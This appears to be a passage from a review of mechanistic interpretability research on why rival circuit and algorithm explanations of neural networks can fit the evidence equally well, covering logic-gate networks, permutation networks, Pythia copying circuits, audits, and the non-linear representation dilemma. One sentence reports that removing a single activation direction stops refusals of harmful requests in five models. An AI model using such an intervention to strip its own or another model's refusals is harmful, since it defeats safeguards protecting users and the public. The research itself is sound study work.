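In networks trained on a single logic gate, Méloux and colleagues' circuit-first search yielded an average of 52.3 circuits and about 107,000 interpretations per network. Their algorithm-first search yielded an average of 2.7 algorithms and 9.9 maps. Interventions account for only part of this gap, because the algorithm-first search also considers fewer candidates.

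The circuit-first counts depend heavily on how the network was trained. Adding random noise to the training inputs lowered the average number of circuits to 28.6 but raised the number of interpretations to 285,000. Showing the network some inputs more often than others increased the number of circuits and the total number of interpretations. Neither change significantly affected the number of algorithms or maps. Training a network to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms it could be matched with, but not the number of maps for each.

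Training does not appear to cause the non-identifiability. Some untrained networks with random weights happen to compute a logic gate, and Méloux and colleagues found several valid explanations for these as well.

Méloux and colleagues found that the number of equivalent circuits grows with model size, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes this growth as dramatic. Part of the reason is that larger networks contain more candidate circuits. Widening both hidden layers from three neurons to four raises the number of connections from 18 to 28, which multiplies the number of ways to delete connections by 1,024. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* confirms that wider hidden layers lead to significantly more equivalent circuits in small networks trained on logic tasks. Training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly associated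 with unique circuits. Task difficulty mattered more, and on simpler tasks the networks collapsed to one causal pathway with increasingly redundant circuits.

Méloux and colleagues also searched a network trained to recognise handwritten digits and found 3,209 valid circuits. The problem is therefore probably not limited to logic gates. But these circuits only had to reproduce the network's outputs in ordinary runs, so the count does not show how many would still fit equally well under intervention.

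### Choosing the smallest circuit

Preferring the smallest circuit to break ties can mislead researchers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example in which a network copies its input into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Each unit alone reproduces the network's behaviour, so preferring the smallest circuit rules out the circuit that contains both units but leaves a tie between A and B.

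Setting one unit at a time gives a different answer. If the input is 1 and a researcher sets A to 0, the output is still 1 because B is still 1. A circuit that contains only A wrongly predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit that contains only B. Only the circuit with both units passes both tests, and the preference for small circuits had excluded it.

"Smallest" can also mean several things. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* illustrates this with a network that combines the outputs of five parts by XOR. One part outputs the input x₂, two output the input x₁, and two output x₁ XOR x₂. The identical pairs cancel out, so the complete network computes x₂. Eight of the 32 subsets of the parts, including the full set, compute x₂.

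The smallest circuit is the single part that equals x₂. A second circuit combines x₁ with "x₁ XOR x₂" to give x₂, and since neither part works alone, deleting parts cannot shrink it. A third circuit contains x₂ and both copies of x₁. Its unnecessary parts are harder to recognise because deleting any one part changes the function, although deleting both copies of x₁ together does not. A search that removes one part at a time could therefore stop at any of these three circuits.

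The size of the smallest circuit also depends on how well a circuit has to perform. In the parity networks that He and colleagues trained, the smallest set of units that succeeds on 90% of swaps can change size during training while the network's accuracy stays the same, because a set may cross the 90% threshold.

### Testing two equally accurate circuits

"Which Circuit is it?", a series of posts from 2026, describes an attempt to choose between circuits that satisfy Méloux and colleagues' standard equally well. The researchers trained a small network on XOR with noisy inputs and found several circuits that were correct on all four standard inputs. They focused on two, #34 and #44, which keep different sets of neurons. The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, has the tests that distinguish them most clearly.

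| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Four standard inputs | Both circuits are correct |
| Noisy inputs | No clear winner |
| Unusual inputs, such as 10 in place of 1 | No clear winner |
| Changing neurons inside the circuit, normal range | #34 is slightly better |
| Changing neurons inside the circuit, extreme values | Most circuits pass |
| Changing neurons outside the circuit, normal range | Both pass |
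| Changing neurons outside the circuit, extreme values | Every circuit fails |
| Sufficiency and necessity | Several circuits score perfectly |
| Completeness and independence | #34 has the highest score |

Tests that used only inputs and outputs were inconclusive. On noisy inputs, #34 gave the same answer as the complete network slightly more often than #44 did, but on inputs near 00, #44 seemed to follow the network's raw scores more closely. In another network, trained almost without noise, #44 withstood noise better than a third circuit, #47, but #47 did better on unusual inputs. Some circuits outperformed the complete network under noise. Training without noise leaves the network's behaviour between and beyond the four standard inputs largely unconstrained, so a circuit's performance there may reveal little about which circuit the network uses.

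Interventions helped more, but extreme ones were not necessarily more informative. Extreme values inside the circuits probably pushed the neurons to the flat ends of their response curve, where further changes have almost no effect and almost any circuit passes the test. Extreme values outside the circuits disrupted the network's behaviour in ways that none of the circuits predicted. This is evidence against the claim that neurons outside the circuit never matter, but it does not help to choose between #34 and #44.

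The last four tests combine two runs of the network, a "clean" run on one input and a "corrupted" run on another. They treat the circuit as one component and the rest of the network as another:

- Sufficiency: copying the clean circuit into the corrupted run should restore the clean output.
- Necessity: copying the corrupted circuit into the clean run should remove the clean output.
- Completeness: copying the clean remainder into the corrupted run should not restore the clean output.
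- Independence: copying the corrupted remainder into the clean run should leave the clean output in place.

Only the independence test favoured #34, although the sufficiency test also combines a clean circuit with a corrupted remainder. The results probably differ because researchers fix the neurons they copy and let the others respond. The circuit's neurons keep their clean values in the sufficiency test, but in the independence test, those in the circuit's later layer can still react to corrupted neurons in the layer before. A circuit that omits something its own neurons depend on can therefore pass the sufficiency test and fail the independence test. Necessity and completeness differ in the same way.

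The tie between #34 and #44 was therefore epistemic, although the evidence for #34 comes from one network and the four patching scores use only the four standard inputs. The label #34 specifies which neurons to keep but not which connections between them, and versions of the circuit with different connections remained tied on all four scores.

If the tests copy only the activations of neurons in the complete network, this result was inevitable, because every version of #34 contains the same neurons. It does not show that the tie is residual. Researchers could instead test whether a single connection matters by changing the value it carries and leaving the neuron's other connections alone. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* suggests studying the network's weights next, instead of its activations.

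## Do rival explanations of trained models survive further tests?

Further interventions would distinguish many of the explanations that tied in small logic networks. Researchers have also tested rival explanations of language models and of a well-studied family of networks that multiply permutations. Some tests distinguished the rivals. Others found them equivalent, meaning only that they performed alike on tests that could have told them apart, not necessarily on every possible intervention. Some rivals were compatible because both were true, and other cases remain undecided.

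### Two sources of ties

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why rival explanations can fit the evidence equally well. In cases of underspecification, at most one of the explanations describes what the network does. In cases of overdetermination, the network contains several causal pathways, each of which is enough to produce the behaviour.

The XOR network whose output gate might be AND or XNOR is a case of underspecification, because ordinary runs are consistent with both gates but the network has only one. The network in which either of two copies of the input, A and B, can turn the output on is a case of overdetermination. "A alone is enough" and "B alone is enough" are both true of this network, so they are not rival explanations, but a claim that the behaviour depends on A and not on B would be false.

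Researchers can reduce underspecification by admitting fewer explanations, for instance only simple ones, but this can't help them choose between A and B, which are interchangeable. Overdetermination requires more targeted interventions, which can reveal that both pathways exist. In a large network the pathways in use may vary with the input, so researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal them.

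### Matrices or cosets?

The dispute over networks that multiply permutations shows how a successful intervention can mislead researchers. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that these networks multiply matrices, but Stander and colleagues later concluded that they combine information about which cosets the permutations belong to. Researchers still use this set-up, for example in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026).

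On the coset account, each neuron adds one number for the left permutation and one for the right. The two numbers cancel (2 and −2, for example) exactly when the product of the permutations belongs to a particular coset, such as the permutations that send item 1 to position 5.

Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks. Flipping the sign of both numbers should do no harm, since they would still cancel, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Flipping only one should ruin the calculation, and accuracy fell to 0%. The account also predicts that ReLU hurts performance, because it turns negative sums into zero, making them look like cancellations. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, accuracy stayed perfect and the average loss, a measure of error, fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argued that the matrix account does not predict this improvement, and that most of the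 evidence for it fits the coset account equally well.

However, Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit, and the results were similar. The successful predictions were therefore weaker evidence for the coset account than they had seemed, since a successful prediction favours an explanation only over rivals that predict something else.

Wu and colleagues' guarantee of accuracy is a stricter test. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the right answer's score leads the others. It then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead exceeds this limit, the real network must give the right answer.

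They applied the test to 100 networks trained on permutations of five items. The coset account guaranteed an accuracy of 0% for every network. Their own account, in which the matrices shuffle a fixed set of vectors, guaranteed 50.4% on average, with most results near either 100% or 0%. In many of the failures, they found specific ways the network departed from their account. The average guarantee was 91.7% for the 55% of networks without these departures.

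A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset account, since the program's assumptions may have been needlessly pessimistic. Wu and colleagues also object that the account is incomplete. Many sets of numbers cancel in the right places, and some also nearly cancel in the wrong places. The account does not specify which numbers the network uses, so it cannot explain why the network performs well.

The observations behind the two earlier accounts are compatible, and both held in all the networks that Wu and colleagues examined. Each neuron's weights came from one basic matrix representation of the permutations and were roughly constant within cosets. The paper proves that a neuron's response to one of its inputs has both properties exactly when it has the form that the newer account describes.

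The newer account also explains why the networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, which had puzzled researchers. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors in the smallest set that the representation can shuffle. That set has five vectors for the first representation and ten for the second, so their circuits need 25 and 100 neurons.

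### Seventy-five circuits for one task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits that look different also work differently. The task is to continue a repeated sequence, so after A B C D … A B C, the model should predict D. The words in each sequence come from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. The researchers extracted 75 circuits, three for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models.

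An automated search starts with all the connections between a model's attention heads and its MLP blocks, which are layers of ordinary neurons. It swaps the signal on a connection for the signal from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated part. If this barely changes the output, the search deletes the connection.

The resulting circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared on average only 37% of their combined connections. But circuits from the same band, extracted with different samples of words, shared only 39%, so most of the variation was not due to word frequency. The small remaining difference was statistically reliable in all five models, and circuits for rarer words were larger in all but the smallest model. Someone who compared only the structures might conclude that the models use a special mechanism to process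 rare words.

If they did, a circuit extracted with rare words should perform badly on common words, and vice versa. In the four larger models, circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy on their own band and 86% to 95% on the others. In the largest model, however, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones. The paper attributes this asymmetry to circuit size, since the larger circuits contain most of the connections in the smaller ones. On a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

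Another transfer test starts from the connections common to all five conditions and adds those specific to one band. The additions improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. The paper describes the additions as connections found in only one condition, but they probably included some found in several, which would make their broad benefit less surprising. The improvements equal the whole accuracy gap between the common connections and the full circuit, yet the paper elsewhere reports that connections found in only one condition contribute almost nothing.

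The results for the shared core are clearer. In the largest model, the connections found in all five conditions achieved only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding connections found in three or four conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. The core includes many of the heads that researchers already associate with copying. Some attend to the previous word, while others find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what came next.

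The interchange tests used the complete models instead of the extracted circuits. The researchers ran a model on a sequence from one band and replaced its activations at the final position with those from a sequence in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the second sequence at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. These results come from the layer where swaps worked best, which was late in each network. They show that the models represent the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but are weaker evidence that the models compute it in the same way.

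#### Could the tests have missed a real difference?

The researchers ran a positive control to check that their method could detect two mechanisms. They trained ten small models on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and use a table memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads impaired copying but not use of the table, while disabling MLP blocks did the reverse.

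In these six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and transferred almost perfectly to new samples. Circuits for different rules overlapped by only 21%, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they use different kinds of component. It is unknown whether it would detect a subtler separation between mechanisms in a pre-trained model.

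The method could also reliably detect only advantages of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Band-specific connections helped their own band slightly more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced deleted signals with zeros instead of signals from corrupted prompts. But zeroing reduced the three largest models almost to chance, so there was little accuracy left to compare. Each connection in a circuit also counts as a single unit across all word positions, so two bands could use the same connection at different positions without the transfer tests revealing it.

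These circuits do not necessarily show overdetermination. The search might be noisy, one function might have several minimal circuits, or the model might contain several independent pathways. The paper finds direct support for noise and for multiple minimal circuits, but not for independent pathways. Removing any one circuit reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%, so the remaining connections could not do the task alone.

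How researchers test a circuit can also hide these differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections the search deleted. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the apparent accuracy of the common core by 85 percentage points.

### How many neurons does it take to change an answer?

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* examines a common kind of demonstration, in which removing a group of neurons changes a model's answer. When the company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". This shows that the group affects the answer, but not whether all 18 neurons are necessary or whether removing other neurons would have the same effect. The paper tests similar groups of 12 neurons in smaller models. Each group has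 only 4,096 subsets, so a computer can test them all.

The first experiment used two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also appeared on rephrased and new questions. These results suggest that the selected neurons hold information about the answer, but the results would also fit if those neurons supplied a constant signal that the model relies on.

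Replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions distinguishes the two explanations. If the neurons held information about Paris, using values from a question about another city should impair the model's performance, but it had almost no effect. The activations barely varied between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53. Setting them to zero had therefore removed a nearly constant signal, which the control with random neurons could not reveal.

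The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The main character is Simba and the killer is Scar. The researcher copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character?") into a run on the full question. In 28 of 32 cases across three model families, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as Simba. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

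Changing a model's preferred answer rarely required the full group of neurons. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed it had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

Alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer's lead was below 4, but in only 4 of 13 where it was higher. This finding is exploratory because the researcher chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data.

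A simple calculation suggests why confidence matters. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the right answer's lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons can reverse it, so two separate groups of five can each do so. If the lead is 4, it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. The measured effects were less uniform than this, but they added up in roughly the same way. Two separate subsets that each change the answer may therefore be parts of one cumulative effect instead of two distinct mechanisms. Either way, the claims that each subset is sufficient are compatible.

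The choice of replacement values mattered less in this experiment. For the neurons selected by zeroing in Qwen3-1.7B, substituting values from an unrelated question did about as much damage as substituting zeros. Unrelated values also did considerable damage when substituted into the neurons selected by copying, so part of the effect of replacing those neurons' values is general disruption rather than the transfer of "Simba".

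The experiments cover few questions and models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. The researcher selected the 12 neurons mainly for their individual effects, so the search could miss neurons that matter only in combination. The researcher also identified the alternative subsets from the models' scores, without checking that each pair made the models write the other answer.

### Audits that need only one example

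He and colleagues audited claims about circuits in seven language models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on three tasks. The tasks were working out which person in a sentence receives something, recalling capital cities, and answering multiple-choice questions. A typical claim is that interchange interventions on some set of at most three attention heads make the model prefer the other prompt's answer more than 90% of the time.

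For each claim, the researchers searched for candidate sets of heads and ran a pilot study to estimate how well the sets worked. Before running the audit on new prompts, they registered the claim, the candidate sets and the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range. Every certified set also passed on a separate sample of prompts.

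Researchers often test many candidates on one batch of prompts and report the best score, which tends to exceed that candidate's true success rate. In simulations with 100 prompts, this practice led to false claims 38% of the time when the best set was half a percentage point below the threshold. The certificates limit such errors to 5%.

The certified claims are existential, so one successful set of heads, called a witness, is enough to prove each of them. This holds even for the claims that allowed the most heads, which covered up to 10²⁶ possible sets. Because another set might work equally well, a certificate does not establish that its witness is the mechanism. Nor does it establish which algorithm the heads carry out. The three uncertified claims have not been refuted, because the method can certify a claim but cannot refute one.

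Showing that no smaller set works requires ruling out every smaller set. Testing all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and testing all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. The results established the exact size of the smallest sufficient set in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. Three models from one family recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the smallest set had two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models.

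Knowing the exact size of the set does not determine which heads belong to it, but an exhaustive search can sometimes identify them. He and colleagues studied five models with the GPT-2 small architecture that differed only in their random training seed. In each model, exactly one pair of heads passed the 90% threshold on the task of identifying the recipient, though larger sets may also pass.

The researchers applied the same approach to how models refuse harmful requests. In five models, they certified that removing a single direction from the activations stops refusals on more than 90% of such requests. Refusal rates fell from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. This is also an existential claim, because the result shows that one such direction exists but does not rule out others.

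### Which rivals did the tests separate?

A single study can contain several kinds of result, so the table sorts claims instead of papers.

| Rival claims | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve neurons hold information about a particular capital, or supply a nearly constant signal | Separated, in favour of the constant signal | Values from other questions had almost no effect |
| Different pairs of heads are enough to identify a recipient | Separated in five small models | Only one pair passed in each model |
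| Rare and common words use different copying circuits | Equivalent on the tests so far | The circuits transferred between bands |
| Separate groups of neurons can each change an answer | Compatible | Each group can be sufficient |
| Permutation networks have matrix patterns or coset patterns | Compatible | Each neuron has both |
| Permutation networks use the newer account's method, or another | Supported in about half the networks, undecided in the rest | The newer account gave strong guarantees for only some networks |
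| Pythia models have one copying pathway, or several | Undecided | No test has disabled several circuits together |
| Two, three or more heads are needed for a task | Undecided in 10 of 16 combinations | The certified upper and lower limits did not meet |

None of the undecided cases is known to be a residual tie. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* proposes disabling several circuits in targeted experiments to test whether a model has independent pathways. Testing larger sets of heads could settle more of the circuit sizes, but the number of sets rises steeply with their size. A model with 576 heads has 165,600 pairs and about 31.7 million sets of three.

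## Can any network be read as running any algorithm?

The explanations compared so far mostly used simple alignment maps, in which a variable corresponds to the activations of a few neurons or attention heads. Causal abstraction also allows maps that combine all the neurons in a layer by any formula. The more freedom researchers allow the map, the more algorithms they can match to a network. With no limit, they may be able to match a network to every algorithm that solves its task, a worry philosophers first raised about matching computations to rocks and walls.

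### Rocks, walls and word processors

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to rules. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) explains his argument using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Radiation and gravity from outside keep altering the rock, so its exact physical condition never repeats, and each of the seven minutes has its own set of conditions, s₁ to s₇. If A stands for "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B for "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock passes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. A different grouping would match the rock to a different automaton.

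Searle (2002), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address first given in 1990, makes a similar claim about a wall. Some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the early word processor WordStar, so by the usual definition the wall is running WordStar, and a big enough wall is running any program that a brain runs. Both philosophers used the argument against computational theories of the mind.

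Chalmers replies that Putnam's map only records what the rock happened to do. A system implements the automaton only if it would move from A to B whenever it was in A, but slightly different surroundings could have made the rock leave the sequence. The requirement also applies to states that the automaton did not visit. If one of its rules is "from C, go to D", a rock in a C condition would have to move to a D condition, but Putnam's map does not assign any conditions to C. Chalmers does not object that groupings such as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" are unnatural, because there seems to be no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states on which to base that objection.

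This reply needs strengthening. Chalmers proves that an object still implements every automaton that takes no inputs if it contains a clock, which reliably steps through a sequence of positions, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and each new dial setting starts a new sequence, to which the map can assign automaton states that earlier sequences did not visit. Chalmers therefore adds structure to the automaton. In his final account, as Geiger and colleagues summarise it in their 2025 paper on computational explanation, the automaton's state has several components, each component corresponds to a part of the system, and the parts affect one another in the same pattern as the components.

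Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* disputes this answer's appeal to what a system would have done. That appeal is hard to avoid for neural networks, because interchange interventions test such counterfactuals. Shagrir points out that even under stricter accounts, one system can implement several complex automata at once. This result is milder than Putnam's and closer to what Méloux and colleagues found in small networks. Searle grants that a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that walls run WordStar, but argues that a physical state would still count as a symbol only because some observer treats it as one.

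### A theorem about neural networks

Causal abstraction meets Chalmers's main demand, because it concerns what a network would do under intervention as well as what it does. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that meeting it is not enough to rule out trivial matches. Geiger and colleagues call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones.

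In this setting, the alignment map converts a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates, in a way that researchers can reverse. Each variable of the algorithm has its own coordinates. To swap a variable, researchers convert the activations, replace that variable's coordinates with their values from a run on another input, convert the result back into activations, and let the rest of the network run. The theorem makes five assumptions:

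- Someone could in principle list all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that makes the network give it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
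- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the same task has some alignment map with perfect IIA. This also holds for swaps of several variables at once, and for swaps of values that themselves result from earlier swaps. The double swaps that refuted some maps of small logic networks would therefore not rule out any of these algorithms.

The proof works because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Suppose a network computes XOR. One possible algorithm copies the first bit into a variable V and outputs 1 if V differs from the second bit. A researcher numbers the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 from 1 to 4 and takes a layer with two coordinates, one for V and one spare. The researcher then chooses a map under which input 1 gives the coordinates (1, 1), input 2 gives (2, 2), and so on. Each coordinate now identifies the whole input, so the first coordinate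 alone determines V.

The researcher now runs the network on 11 and replaces the first coordinate with the one from a run on 01. The result is (2, 4), a mixed pair that no ordinary run produces, so the researcher can choose which activations it stands for. According to the algorithm, V is now 0 and the second input is 1, so the output should be 1. The researcher therefore assigns (2, 4) to some unused activations from which the later layers output 1. Once the researcher has done the same for the other 11 mixed pairs, the algorithm has perfect IIA.

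A different algorithm can fit the same layer equally well. Suppose V is 1 if at least one input is 1, and the algorithm outputs 1 if V is 1 and the inputs are not both 1. After the same swap, V is 1 and both inputs are 1, so the algorithm should output 0. For this algorithm, the researcher assigns (2, 4) to activations that make the network output 0. Neither map depends on whether the network calculates V.

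If there are infinitely many inputs, the researcher needs infinitely many unused activations. The first assumption guarantees that all the mixed combinations can be listed. Activations are real numbers, and no list can include every real number, so there are always unused ones left. The proof builds such a map layer by layer, using the spare coordinates to carry information about earlier variables forward. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting because it requires perfect information about the network's structure and internal states.

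The assumptions are idealised but plausible. The paper proves that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly meet the second when their weights are still random, if activations are exact real numbers. ReLU can destroy information, but the researchers observed no two inputs with the same activations in the small networks they tested. A language model with a large vocabulary might be unable to produce some words, whatever its activations, though this seems rare in practice. Real computers store activations with limited precision, so the argument about endless supplies holds only approximately.

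The same argument applies to claims about a network's goals. In the video game where the coin always lies at the right-hand edge, "head for the coin" and "head for the edge" produce the same moves. If a network that plays the game meets the assumptions, then for each of these algorithms, some unrestricted map matches the network to it.

### Activations that no input produces

The theorem covers only activations that inputs can produce, either in ordinary runs or through swaps. Sutter and colleagues call interventions limited to these activations "input-restricted" and note that practitioners normally use the same restriction. In the XOR example, the layer has 16 such settings, four from ordinary runs and 12 from swaps.

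V has only two values, so the swaps already include every intervention on the algorithm, but they include almost none of the possible interventions on the network. If a researcher starts from one of the 16 settings and raises a neuron's activation by 0.001, the output will probably stay the same, but the theorem doesn't establish what value V now has or whether the algorithm would still predict the output correctly.

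The two XOR algorithms and their maps therefore agree with the network on every interchange intervention, but the theorem does not show that they are interventionally equivalent. In the residual tie between "h1 and h2" and "h1 and not g", a simple rule (g is the negation of h2) translated every prediction of one rival into a prediction of the other. The lookup-table maps come with no such rule. A defender could extend them to more activations, and a contrived enough extension might keep every prediction correct. The theorem does not provide such an extension or rule one out, so it leaves open whether the tie is epistemic or residual.

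### Good scores for untrained networks

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice. To test this, Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map on examples of swaps, without changing the network. The simplest kind assigns variables to individual neurons. A linear map rotates the layer's coordinates, so a variable can correspond to a direction across many neurons. The non-linear maps are reversible neural networks whose size the researchers can vary.

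The first task resembles the toy example with two pairs of inputs, except that each input is a list of four numbers. The network has three hidden layers of 16 neurons and is more than 99% accurate. With linear maps, an algorithm that checks both pairs separately fitted the earlier layers well but the third much less well. Researchers often take such a pattern as a sign of where a network stores a variable. With non-linear maps, the pattern disappeared and IIA was close to perfect in every layer. Even when the network's weights were still random, the most complex map reached an IIA above 80%.

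For one algorithm, which copies the first input and computes the answer from there, IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the activations contained the first input but the map was too small to use it.

In the second task, Pythia language models complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet the researchers aligned the algorithm with untrained models of all four sizes, down to 31 million parameters, with an IIA of 100%. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA at every step they examined, including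 step 0. Linear maps gave near-perfect IIA only once training was complete.

The theorem does not predict these results, because an untrained network violates the fifth assumption. High scores are still possible because IIA counts only runs that include a swap. In those runs the activations pass through the map, which can change them to values that make even a random network give the required answer. A high score may therefore reflect what the map has learned about the task.

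The most informative experiments used networks with a known algorithm. The task involves three pairs of inputs. If a, b and c mean that the first, second and third pairs match, respectively, the answer is yes when a and b are both true or b and c are both true. An AND-first algorithm computes "a and b" and "b and c", then checks whether either is true. An OR-first algorithm computes b and "a or c", then checks whether both are true. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the AND-first variables in particular neurons of its second layer, and another to store the OR-first variables.

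| Algorithm built into the network | Kind of map | IIA for AND-first | IIA for OR-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND-first | Linear | About 100% | About 75% |
| AND-first | Non-linear | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| OR-first | Linear | About 65% | About 100% |
| OR-first | Non-linear | Perfect | Perfect |

The algorithm that the researchers had built in scored higher under linear maps, while the two algorithms scored almost the same under non-linear maps. For example, suppose the AND-first network runs on an input where only c is true, and a researcher copies in b from an input where only b is true. Under the OR-first algorithm, the answer should become yes, because b and "a or c" are now both true. But "a and b" and "b and c" are false in both runs, so if the layer held only those two variables, no swap between the runs could change the answer. For a non-linear map to produce the yes, the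 activations must also contain other information about the inputs, from which the map constructs a variable for b.

### Why linear maps are not a cure

Allowing only linear maps would have given the right answer for both of these networks. Another reason to favor linear maps is that if a weighted sum can recover some information, later layers can probably recover it too. But networks can also store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude. A linear map would not recover variables of this kind. Researchers who allow only linear maps may therefore miss what a network does, while those who allow any map can find things that it does not do. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma.

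A later paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), shows that the second mistake can also occur with linear maps. It starts with the absurd hypothesis that in English, the gender of a singular subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. "The man next to the counter" would continue with "is", and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". No competent language model follows this rule. We could add one neuron to a model, with an activation of −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and no outgoing connections. The model would behave exactly as before, because the neuron cannot affect anything.

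A linear map can nevertheless make the rule appear true. Suppose another direction in the same layer controls the verb, where negative values produce "is" and positive values produce "are", and both sentences have a value of −0.5. The map defines a new coordinate at 45 degrees to both this direction and the useless neuron. Copying that coordinate from the sentence about the woman into the sentence about the man changes the neuron from −1 to 0 and the verb direction from −0.5 to +0.5, so the model now prefers "are". The coordinate differed between the sentences because of the useless neuron, and copying it changed the verb because it also includes a direction that has nothing to do with gender.

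The paper calls the combined coordinate a parasite feature. It requires one direction that separates the inputs into two groups and another that steers the output, which the model does not itself connect. The paper proves that an invertible linear map can join any two such directions if

$$\frac{m + t}{s} < \frac{d}{r}$$

The map has to turn a difference between inputs into a change in the output, and the condition ensures that some amplification gives a change of the right size. Inputs from different groups differ by at least s along the separating direction. Once amplified, this difference must move even the most extreme state, at a distance of m from zero, past the threshold t on the other side, so the amplification must exceed (m + t)/s. Inputs from the same group differ by at most r. Once amplified, this difference must stay smaller than d, the shortest distance from any state to a threshold,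 or swaps within a group would change the output too. The amplification must therefore stay below d/r. Both bounds can be met if the groups are tight and well separated. The paper proves a similar theorem for pure rotations, under stricter conditions.

The researchers then looked for parasite features in real models, without adding any neurons. They used a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, this made a subject's gender control the number of the verb. Rotations alone had some effect but were much less consistent.

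The gender rule is implausible, but a second case tested a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously. An established benchmark includes the hypothesis that models add two-digit numbers using a "carry the one" variable. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying the variable from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that gets more than 99% of such sums right. With the slightly more flexible map, most swaps in the best layer produced the predicted answer.

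Two further checks suggested that this success was spurious. First, the researchers moved the activations to points throughout the two-coordinate space, including points that no swap would reach, and recorded the outputs. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. In the same test on genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. Second, they deleted both coordinates. Accuracy on addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and about 99.1% when they deleted two random coordinates instead. Models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model does not use the coordinates to add.

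The same separation between sums with and without a carry could also be used to change the answer by amounts other than 10, and no method of carrying makes such changes. Llama may still have a carry variable, perhaps in a non-linear form, but the successful swaps are not good evidence for it.

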